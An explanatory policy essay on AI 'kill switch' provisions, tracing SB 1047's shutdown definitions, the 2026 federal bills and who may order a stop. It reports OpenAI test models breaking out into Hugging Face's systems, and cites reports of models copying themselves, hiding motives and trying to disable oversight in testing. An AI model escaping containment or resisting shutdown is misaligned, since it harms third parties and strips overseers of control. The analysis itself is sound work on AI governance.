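# Shutdown mandates in AI legislation: how bills have required a kill switch and why such provisions get dropped

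## What a shutdown mandate is and why legislators propose one

A shutdown mandate, popularly called a "kill switch", is a legal provision that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be stoppable or lets someone order a stop. Such provisions target the few companies that train the largest AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislature passed one in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a broader safety bill that the governor vetoed. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act that September. Neither had become law by late November 2026, with only weeks left in that Congress.

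### The forms a mandate can take

The mildest form is a capability duty, which requires the developer to build and keep the means to stop its system but does not itself require a shutdown. Kennedy's bill is of this kind. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he would let the companies, rather than the federal government, decide whether to use the switch.

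An order power lets a public authority require a developer to shut down an AI system or restrict it, for example by slowing it or cutting off certain users. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines an order power with a capability duty. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Secretary could order them to use it after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Without the capability duty, an official may order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. The order power is also needed because the decision would otherwise stay with the company, which pays for the shutdown.

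A legislature can also write a duty to stop into the law itself, so that a specified event or finding, called a trigger, makes the duty apply without anyone issuing an order. The effect of such a law depends heavily on how drafters word the trigger and who first judges that it has occurred, which in practice will often be the company. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this form without adopting it. It requires the Secretary to consider a graduated framework, from throttling to full shutdown, for cases with evidence of a credible risk, and leaves the rest to rulemaking.

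A disclosure duty differs from all of these because it requires a developer to publish safety plans or report incidents. A company can fully comply with it and still have no way to stop its model. Bills often include both a disclosure duty and a shutdown mandate, but a legislature can remove one and keep the other.

### What there is to stop

Training a large AI model produces its weights, the numbers the model has learned. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire functioning model, so anyone who has both and suitable computers can run it. Running a trained model to answer a request or take an action is called inference. When someone types a question into a commercial chatbot, inference happens on servers that the company owns or rents, and the user receives only the answer. The company can stop inference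 by shutting down those servers.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software, is harder to shut down because stopping inference does not undo what it has already done. Payments it has sent are not reversed, and a program it started on someone else's machine may keep running.

With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, so the developer can switch off only its own copies. A drafter has to decide whether the duty to stop a model extends to its derivatives, including those in other people's hands. Derivatives are copies of a model, whether unmodified, fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) or combined with other software. In a CNBC interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued for urgency by pointing to hacks by "closed-weight models", which are easier to shut down because their weights stay with the developer.

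Even for closed models, the terms need care. The AI Kill Switch Act uses "inference" and "model weights" without defining either. It lists stopping inference, terminating user access and shutting down the technology as separate actions, but does not define shutting down. Terminating user access could leave a model running inside the company that made it.

### How a bill's text changes

After a member introduces a bill, a committee can rewrite it, as can the full chamber during debate. Both chambers must pass identical wording, and the version sent to the governor or president is called the enrolled bill. The governor or president must sign or veto an ordinary policy bill as a whole, even if they object to only one clause. In New York, the governor often signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill amending it, so the text that ends up in force differs from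 the one the chambers originally passed.

The AI Kill Switch Act is still at an early stage. U.S. House of Representatives records list it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it to try again.

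On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the Senate never voted on the merits of a shutdown duty.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will control them from January 2027, but they do not hold the presidency. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalls President Trump's promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. She also describes AI as one of the few areas with bipartisan support, which might make him less likely to veto AI bills.

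A shutdown clause can fail to become law in different ways. A committee narrows it, one senator blocks the bill that contains it, the whole bill is vetoed, or the sponsor of a later bill leaves it out. Explaining why a clause is missing from a statute requires knowing which of these happened.

### The incident behind the 2026 bills

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for it. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research prototype. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Press reports, such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), used the word "rogue". Lieu and Moran introduced their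 bill two days after the disclosure.

Critics noticed the two-day turnaround, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to one event. But the sponsors already had a draft, since the version on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The incident gave them an occasion to introduce it and brought much of their audience.

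It may also explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. This breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### The argument for a mandate

The argument for a shutdown mandate begins with harms that grow for as long as a system keeps running. For these, stopping quickly matters as much as deciding to stop. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), claims that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A company that has already worked out how to halt its system should need less time than one that has to improvise. The argument is strongest for agents, which act over hours or days. A mandate does not help with harm that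 happens in an instant, and stopping a system does not repair the damage it has already done.

Another reason for a mandate is that testing before release will not find every flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards, but Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would. If a developer expects to learn of serious flaws after release, a law that applies only before release will not address them.

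Developers also have a financial incentive to keep a model running, because stopping it loses revenue and angers customers, while part of the harm from carrying on falls on outsiders, as it fell on Hugging Face. That is a reason to doubt that companies will always stop soon enough on their own, although the events of 2026 do not include a clear refusal. OpenAI deactivated its prototype after the breach and accepted controls that slowed its research. When the government demanded in June that Anthropic cut off users, the company complied the same day while disputing the reason. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that he and six technology executives signed in September as voluntary. Supporters of a mandate doubt that voluntary restraint would hold when a stop is very expensive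 and the evidence is disputed, and nobody has yet observed whether it would.

### Who can compel a stop without a statute

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed an export licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the result was effectively a global shutdown, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts.

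Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible and the facts murky. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter became public, was more doubtful, calling the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Its main objection concerns the word "release". Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented.

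A company sued on 23 June, but the order ended before any ruling settled the matter. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The government can stop a model without new legislation, and it did so within hours, but it had no public standard for doing so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use, which leave the industry and the public guessing about the threat. Export law is also poorly suited to the purpose, since restricting a malfunctioning agent to American users doesn't make it safer. Anthropic itself, in the statement disputing the order, supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent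 and grounded in technical facts. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu and Moran also complain that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly".

### Why a shutdown duty and not a licence or a ban

A shutdown duty lets a developer release its model but attaches a condition to running it. This is more modest than a licence, which requires permission before release, or a ban, which forbids the product altogether. Legislators have considered these stronger proposals at the same time. When Kennedy's bill was about to appear, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, discussed it alongside a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and a push by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects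 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the same range of proposals, from mandatory kill switches to outright bans.

Shutdown mandates are modest enough to attract people who want different things. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, supports the House bill because he expects it to speed the industry up, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group worried about human extinction, supports the same bill as a step towards something stricter. The sponsors also cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. A legislator can accept any of these reasons without deciding how dangerous AI is. The House bill does resemble licensing a little, since an official who can order a model switched off after release has some of the leverage of a licensing authority.

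### Objections in principle

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in Reason that a mandate could make companies less careful. They might otherwise compete to be safer, but under a mandate they would build only what the rule requires, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". Any minimum standard carries this risk, especially one that is easy to meet on paper. But Thierer assumes that companies already compete on their ability to stop their systems. Beall claims that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers. If he is right, the market should supply much of the capability without a law. The better reply to Thierer is that competition for customers does not protect everyone else. Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test, so such competition would not have protected it.

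Thierer also fears that a government able to switch off an information system could use that power to suppress speech, and he raises the First Amendment. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of this worry. The objection applies to the power to order a shutdown but barely to a duty to maintain the ability to shut down, which is one reason to draft the two separately. Supporters can answer that officials already used such power in the June letter, with fewer limits than a statute would set. This answer holds only if the statute does set limits and officials use it instead of the older, vaguer export power, which the House bill leaves in place.

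His third concern is China, whose AI systems American law does not govern. He compares AI with commercial drones, where years of approvals held American firms back while China, with looser rules, took the market. The comparison fits a licence better than a shutdown duty, because waiting for permission slowed the drone makers. A shutdown duty still costs money, though, and customers abroad may well hesitate to depend on a system that the US government can turn off.

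On the Senate floor, Rand Paul objected that the mandate was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy answered that another study would mean more delay. Legislators usually use thresholds to narrow a bill's scope. The House bill, for instance, covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These thresholds would exclude a prescription tool unless a company of that size built it on a model of that size, in which case Paul's objection would still apply.

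The remaining objection is that the term "kill switch" suggests a single device operated by one person. A large model runs on many machines, often in several data centres, and other businesses build their own services on it. Before shutting it down, someone has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough, and accept what else will stop working. In July, Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity on their own systems, while OpenAI's security team detected it from OpenAI's side. Containment had begun before the two companies were in touch, and a switch at OpenAI could not have done all of this. A model may also resist shutdown. Semafor listed copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives and disabling the switch as ways it could do so, and reported that models had already tried all three. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, an advocacy group that backs the House bill, says the copying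 and the attempts to disable oversight occurred in controlled testing.

Drafters have partly addressed this criticism. The House bill lists a range of actions instead of a single switch, directs the Secretary to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and mentions moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Requiring a company to be able to shut down its systems can also force it to settle in advance who decides and in what order the systems go off, which is useful even if no one ever orders a shutdown. But the duty covers only what the company controls, and a bill has to define that in terms a court can apply.

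## Defining what has to stop: California's SB 1047 from first draft to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill applied to developers of very large models and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It would have required developers to write safety plans, report incidents and refrain from silencing whistleblowers. They would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". How much this required depended on the bill's definition of the term, which legislators rewrote as the bill advanced.

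*Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The Senate amended the bill five times, on 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April and 16 May, and passed it by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly, which narrowed the shutdown clause, amended the bill five more times, on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and passed it on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended version the next day, and the enrolled bill is dated 3 September.

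### The February definition

The first draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and "all copies and derivative models" from running on any computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person".

The phrase "a person" made the bill's definition of a full shutdown ambiguous. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group, and the shutdown definition did not tie the phrase to the developer. If it meant the developer, the developer only had to be able to turn off the copies it held or ran, including those on rented servers, since the definition mentioned machines "remotely provided by agreement". If it meant anyone, the developer also had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop.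 The wording may have been loose because the same definition also applied to operators of computing clusters, the large banks of linked machines on which companies train models. The bill required these operators to be able to enact a full shutdown in an emergency.

Under the bill's February version, a developer had to have the shutdown capability in place before it started training a model. It could free itself from this duty by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, even after others modified it. A developer could make the finding before training if the planned model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had such a determination. It could also make the finding after training, based on tests.

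Each developer's safety plan also had to describe the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown". If the attorney general sued over a violation, a court could order a full shutdown of the model. An earlier version of the bill, but not the enrolled one, would also have had a new state office issue guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. That guidance would not have changed the governor's existing emergency powers, and no official would have gained a new power to order a shutdown directly.

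### Changes in the Senate

The Senate did not change the definition. The California Legislature's text of 8 April repeats it, and the Assembly's June text strikes out the same wording, so it was still in the bill on 16 May. Senators instead amended the rules on who could avoid the duty. On 16 April they replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption" in the bill, now titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The standard was the same, but developers could now choose whether to seek the exemption, whereas earlier drafts had required every developer to decide whether the standard was met.

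The spring drafts also covered developers that mistakenly cleared a model in good faith. Such a developer stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. This came close to a statutory duty to stop, triggered when the company discovered its own mistake. It applied even though the exemption had excused these companies from building a means of stopping.

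These drafts covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the total number of arithmetic steps in the training run. The law firm Benesch noted that this was similar to the criteria in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the March text, describes a second criterion, which covered any model that a person could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one above the threshold. The comparison was with models of 2024, so a later model that matched them with less computing would still have been covered. The Assembly removed this second criterion on 5 June and added a cost threshold of $100 million. That change mattered in September, when the governor complained that the bill overlooked smaller models.

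### The open-weight objection

The developer of an open-weight model can shut down only its own copies. On a broad reading, the February definition required the developer to be able to shut down downloaded copies too, and to have that ability before training began. A company that planned to publish its weights could not honestly claim that ability. It would have had to keep the weights private, obtain the exemption, or build in a way to disable every copy, if that is technically possible.

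A court would probably have rejected the broad reading, since courts are reluctant to read a law as demanding the impossible. But the February text allowed a penalty for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For a model that cost $100 million by that measure, the penalty could have reached $10 million, and a company deciding whether to publish weights would not want to depend on how a court interpreted "a person".

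Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, opposed the bill on open-source grounds. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter to lawmakers in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". In the same sentence, Sherman complained of missing standards and fragmented regulation, so he was criticizing the whole bill rather than the shutdown clause in particular.

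The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, addresses a more specific worry about the clause, that open-source models would come with a built-in kill switch. To "set the record straight", it says the models that open-source users download "will not contain an immutable kill switch", because developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". The analysis describes the bill with the committee's proposed amendments, so this assurance rested partly on wording that was new that month. It also records Wiener's commitment to keep refining the bill's terminology.

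### Two repairs in June

The Assembly first tried to narrow the definition on 5 June. The California Legislature's text of that date replaced "a person" with a "nonderivative model developer", meaning the developer of the original model, or an operator of a computing cluster. A copy on a stranger's laptop therefore no longer had to be shut down. The amendment also excluded any covered model that someone had access to under a licence that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties did not negotiate separately.

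That describes an open-weight release, where anyone who accepts the standard terms gets the model. It also describes an ordinary chatbot subscription, since a customer who clicks "accept" has not negotiated anything and the company does not decide case by case whom to admit. Taken literally, the exclusion could have removed a developer's own mass-market service from the shutdown duty, defeating the duty's purpose. Drafters had used the type of licence as a stand-in for whether the developer still controlled the copy, but a developer can offer a model on standard terms and keep control of it.

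The committee's June amendments simplified the definition of a full shutdown to stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's summary of the new definition has no exclusion based on licences. An exclusion was unnecessary because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a developer does not control a copy that someone else has downloaded. By 22 August legislators had attached the same condition to the covered model, so the duty applied to a running copy only if a developer controlled it.

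Although these amendments reduced the number of copies a developer had to be able to stop, they also made the clause stricter by applying it to more developers. The committee eliminated the limited duty exemption, which had let developers avoid the shutdown requirement by certifying that their model was safe. Every developer of a covered model now needed the capability, including those with no reason to think their model dangerous. The committee also removed the rule about good-faith errors, since developers could no longer claim the exemption by mistake.

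### What the enrolled bill required

The bill that the California Legislature enrolled on 3 September defines a full shutdown as stopping "the training of a covered model", a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. The February definition did not include training. The addition matters because a model can cause trouble before its developer considers it finished, for example if it has access to tools during training.

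Developers had to implement the shutdown capability "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed it in July among the duties that came before training, so the timing survived the summer's revisions. The duty therefore applied whether or not the company ever released the model. Unlike the House's AI Kill Switch Act, such a rule would have covered the unreleased prototype in OpenAI's 2026 breach if the prototype's training had passed the thresholds.

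The enrolled text does not define "promptly" or prescribe a method or test for the shutdown. But from 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying with its duties, including the shutdown requirement.

A developer carrying out a full shutdown also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement, which was not in the June text, allows for the possibility that hospitals or power companies depend on the model by the time something goes wrong. It does not specify what a developer should do when continuing and stopping are both seriously dangerous. Because it mentions "particular covered model derivatives", it seems to allow for switching some versions off later than others, although the definition requires all of them to stop in the end.

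The bill let each developer decide when a shutdown had to happen, by describing in its safety and security protocol "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". February's wording had referred to conditions that would require a shutdown, which sounds more binding. But another provision required the developer to ensure that the protocol was implemented "as written", so a company that kept its model running after its stated conditions were met would have broken that provision. This gave companies a reason to write conditions that were vague or very hard to meet. The public had some chance of noticing if they did, because the developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the attorney general on request.

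The attorney general could seek an injunction over a missing shutdown capability before any harm occurred. Civil penalties could be imposed only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and were capped at 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The enrolled text no longer lists a full shutdown among the orders a court may issue, although it allows injunctions and any other relief the court thinks appropriate.

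### The thresholds

A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million at average market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on the shutdown duty for it.

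California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two operation counts each year from 2027. The dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation, and the agency could not have lowered them. It could therefore have extended the bill to models trained with less computing, but not to a model that cost $50 million to train, even if that model proved dangerous.

The $10 million figure seems to have caused a drafting error. In the committee's June summary, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if its fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which left no gap between derivatives and new covered models. The enrolled bill keeps that ceiling but adds that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, although most fine-tuning is cheap. Legislators almost certainly did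 not intend this. The bill's list of derivatives separately includes copies combined with other software, which would cover many fine-tuned versions in practice, and a closing section required courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could still have argued that a cheaply fine-tuned copy fell outside both definitions.

### What cloud providers had to be able to shut down

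The duty on operators of computing clusters changed along with the duty on developers. In February, an operator needed to be able to enact "a full shutdown in the event of an emergency", which depended on the same unclear definition. The committee's June version covered any resources being used to train a covered model. By September, an operator had to be able to shut down any resources "being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The duty now covered running models as well as training them, and because it referred to "models" in general, it could apply to models below the thresholds.

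The duty applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A cluster at that threshold, running continuously at full capacity, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Universities and companies with small clusters would mostly have been exempt.

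An operator needed written policies and procedures for implementing the shutdown capability, and records of who the customer was and whether it intended to train a covered model. It did not have to monitor its customers' models or decide when one had become dangerous. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. These sums are small compared with the cost of a training run over $100 million.

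The cluster provision was valuable because it did not depend on the developer's cooperation. If a developer could not or would not stop a large training run on rented machines, the owner of the machines could. But the bill still called this a "full shutdown". Its definition of that term now concerned covered models that a developer controlled, and made little sense when applied to "resources". A separate term for turning off machines rented to a customer would have avoided the problem.

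### One model under the first and last texts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million, and has no exemption under the February text. The developer runs a chatbot on rented servers. It also licenses a copy of the model to a cloud company, which runs it on its own machines and sells access. An insurance company spends $2 million fine-tuning a version that stays on the developer's servers. Later, the developer publishes the weights and a student downloads them. The table shows which of these the developer had to be able to stop.

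| What is running | Text of 7 February | Enrolled text of 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Unclear, since the definition does not mention training | Yes |
| The developer's chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| The cloud company's licensed copy | Yes if "a person" means anyone, otherwise doubtful | Only if the developer controls it |
| The insurer's fine-tuned version | Yes | Probably, despite the $10 million wording |
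| The student's downloaded copy | Yes if "a person" means anyone, otherwise no | No |

At the prices in this example, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, and the fine-tuning ceiling of 3 × 10^25 costs $30 million. On the literal reading, only a version that cost between $10 million and $30 million to fine-tune would be a derivative because of its fine-tuning. The insurer's version, at $2 million, would count as a derivative only if it ran in combination with other software or if a court ignored the mistake. If the insurer had moved its version to its own machines, the developer would not have controlled it and would not have had to shut it down, whatever the fine-tuning cost.

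It is less clear whether the developer controls the cloud company's copy, because the enrolled bill does not define control. If the developer can suspend the copy remotely, it probably controls it. If the contract only entitles the developer to ask the cloud company to stop, a court could decide either way. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the requirement as applying to models that firms "directly control", which would exclude a copy that the developer can stop only through someone else. But the word "directly" does not appear in the definition.

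The cluster provision would not have covered this copy, because it applied to models under a customer's control and the cloud company was running the copy for itself. The cloud company was not a developer either, since it had not trained anything. A powerful model could therefore have been in wide commercial use without anyone being required to be able to shut it down. The 5 June text had briefly covered this copy, because the copy was on a cluster operator's machines under a negotiated licence.

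### What the narrower definition gave up

For downloaded copies, the loss was smaller than it looks, because a legal requirement to stop a copy doesn't give a developer the means to do it. If courts had adopted the broad wording, its practical effect would have been to discourage companies from publishing the weights of their largest models. People who think such releases are too dangerous may regret losing that effect, but a legislature that wants to restrict them can do so openly and set out the conditions.

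Two other provisions of the enrolled bill still covered derivatives that the developer did not control. One prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, meaning one of the catastrophes the bill listed. The other required developers to take reasonable care, before release, to put safeguards in place for derivatives. A company publishing weights would thus have had to consider what strangers might do with the weights, even though it no longer had to be able to stop them. This helps explain why changing the shutdown clause did not end the open-source opposition to the bill.

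More seriously, the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as a stolen copy or one that a model had made of itself on someone else's server. These are among the situations in which people most want a kill switch. The enrolled bill did count theft or "escape" of the weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the developer would have had to report it to the attorney general within 72 hours. A cloud operator might have been able to help if the thief was a very large customer, but running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one and would often have gone unnoticed.

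The legislature could have kept the shutdown requirement for licensed copies, because a developer negotiating with a cloud company can insist on a technical means of suspending the model, or on a promise to stop it within an hour of being told to. The broad February wording would have pushed developers to include such terms. Under the September wording, a developer that handed over control completely would have had to be able to stop fewer copies than one that kept some control for safety. Legislators could have avoided this bad incentive, without affecting open-weight models, by requiring developers to keep a shutdown right in every licence they negotiate.

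### The veto

The legislature presented SB 1047 to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns about innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's actual risks. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system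 performed them, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and supported clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the argument that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, but it had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

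Newsom's veto message does not mention a kill switch, a full shutdown, open-source models or derivatives. His summary of the bill mentions only "certain safeguards and policies" and a new state board. In context, his phrase about "controlling" the technology refers to regulating AI in general. The shutdown clause failed because he rejected the whole bill.

Newsom may have disliked the shutdown clause without saying so in his veto message. His complaint about basic functions would apply to the shutdown duty as much as to any other, since a developer had to be able to stop a covered model whatever people used it for. But the message provides no evidence that the clause caused the veto. A drafter who accepted its stated reasons would have revised the definition of a covered model and could have left the definition of a full shutdown unchanged. Axios reported that Newsom was now working with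 Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and with other researchers and industry leaders. When Wiener returned with SB 53 the following year, he left out the shutdown duty.

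## Deciding who may order a shutdown and on what evidence

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided when to shut its model down, based on conditions it wrote itself. Three proposals from 2026 would also let a public authority make that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act gives this power to the US Secretary of Homeland Security. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause that would have let a minister shut down data centres, which house the servers that run AI models. In November, a report requested by Governor Newsom recommended that California be able to order a shutdown in an emergency. Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act instead leaves activation to the companies.

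The House bill is in committee, the British clause failed, and the Californian proposal is a recommendation with no legal force. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who may trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill and the British clause answer some of these questions in more detail than the public debate suggests, but they are weakest on how a shutdown order ends.

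### Which companies the House bill covers

The House bill's $100 million computing threshold depends on prevailing American cloud prices, which the Secretary determines. The bill does not specify which date's prices apply. If cloud prices halved, the calculated training cost of a $150 million model would fall to $75 million, and the model would arguably no longer be covered, even though it was no safer.

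The bill covers a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate a system above that threshold, or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to third parties through a hosted service or a programming interface. And it and its affiliates must have had at least $500 million in combined gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. A software company that builds on someone else's model can therefore be covered if its product earns enough. The bill exempts an entity that runs or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

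The revenue test covers established companies more reliably than new ones. A start-up that released its first large model in January would be outside the bill until at least the following January, however capable the model was. Even an established developer might not be covered, because "such technology" could mean only the newest model, which earned nothing the year before. A court would probably read the phrase to cover all of a company's large models together, but a drafter could settle the point with a few words.

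The Secretary could close some of these gaps by updating the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors to weigh include the burden on small businesses, the potential for advances in cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities, and how developers make model weights available. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that officials would also decide which incidents count. But the draft that Lieu posted fixes the definition of an incident in the statute, so only Congress could change it.

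### Who decides

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect civilian networks. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order. The bill requires only that the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, and it sets no standard of proof.

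Sobel's clause gave the decision to a Secretary of State, a senior minister who runs a British government department. The minister would have needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that a defined emergency existed, a test that courts know how to apply. The text in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) shows that the clause only allowed ministers to make regulations granting the power. Even if Parliament had passed the clause, nobody could have ordered a shutdown under it until the government made those regulations.

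California has not said which official could order a shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would give the authority to "the state". It announces a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency developed in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. An emergency office is used to acting within hours, while an agency that oversees AI companies would understand the models better. A bill would have to choose between them or make one advise the other.

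A minister or cabinet secretary can act quickly and has to answer for the result, but may have other dealings with the company, as a customer, critic or political ally. A proposed California ballot initiative would instead set up a commission to review AI companies' protection plans, certify them each year and issue emergency orders, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Because it would review the plans every year, the commission would already know something about a company's systems when an emergency began. Commissions tend to be slower, though, so a drafter who wants one should probably let its chair issue a short-term order alone and have the full commission confirm it.

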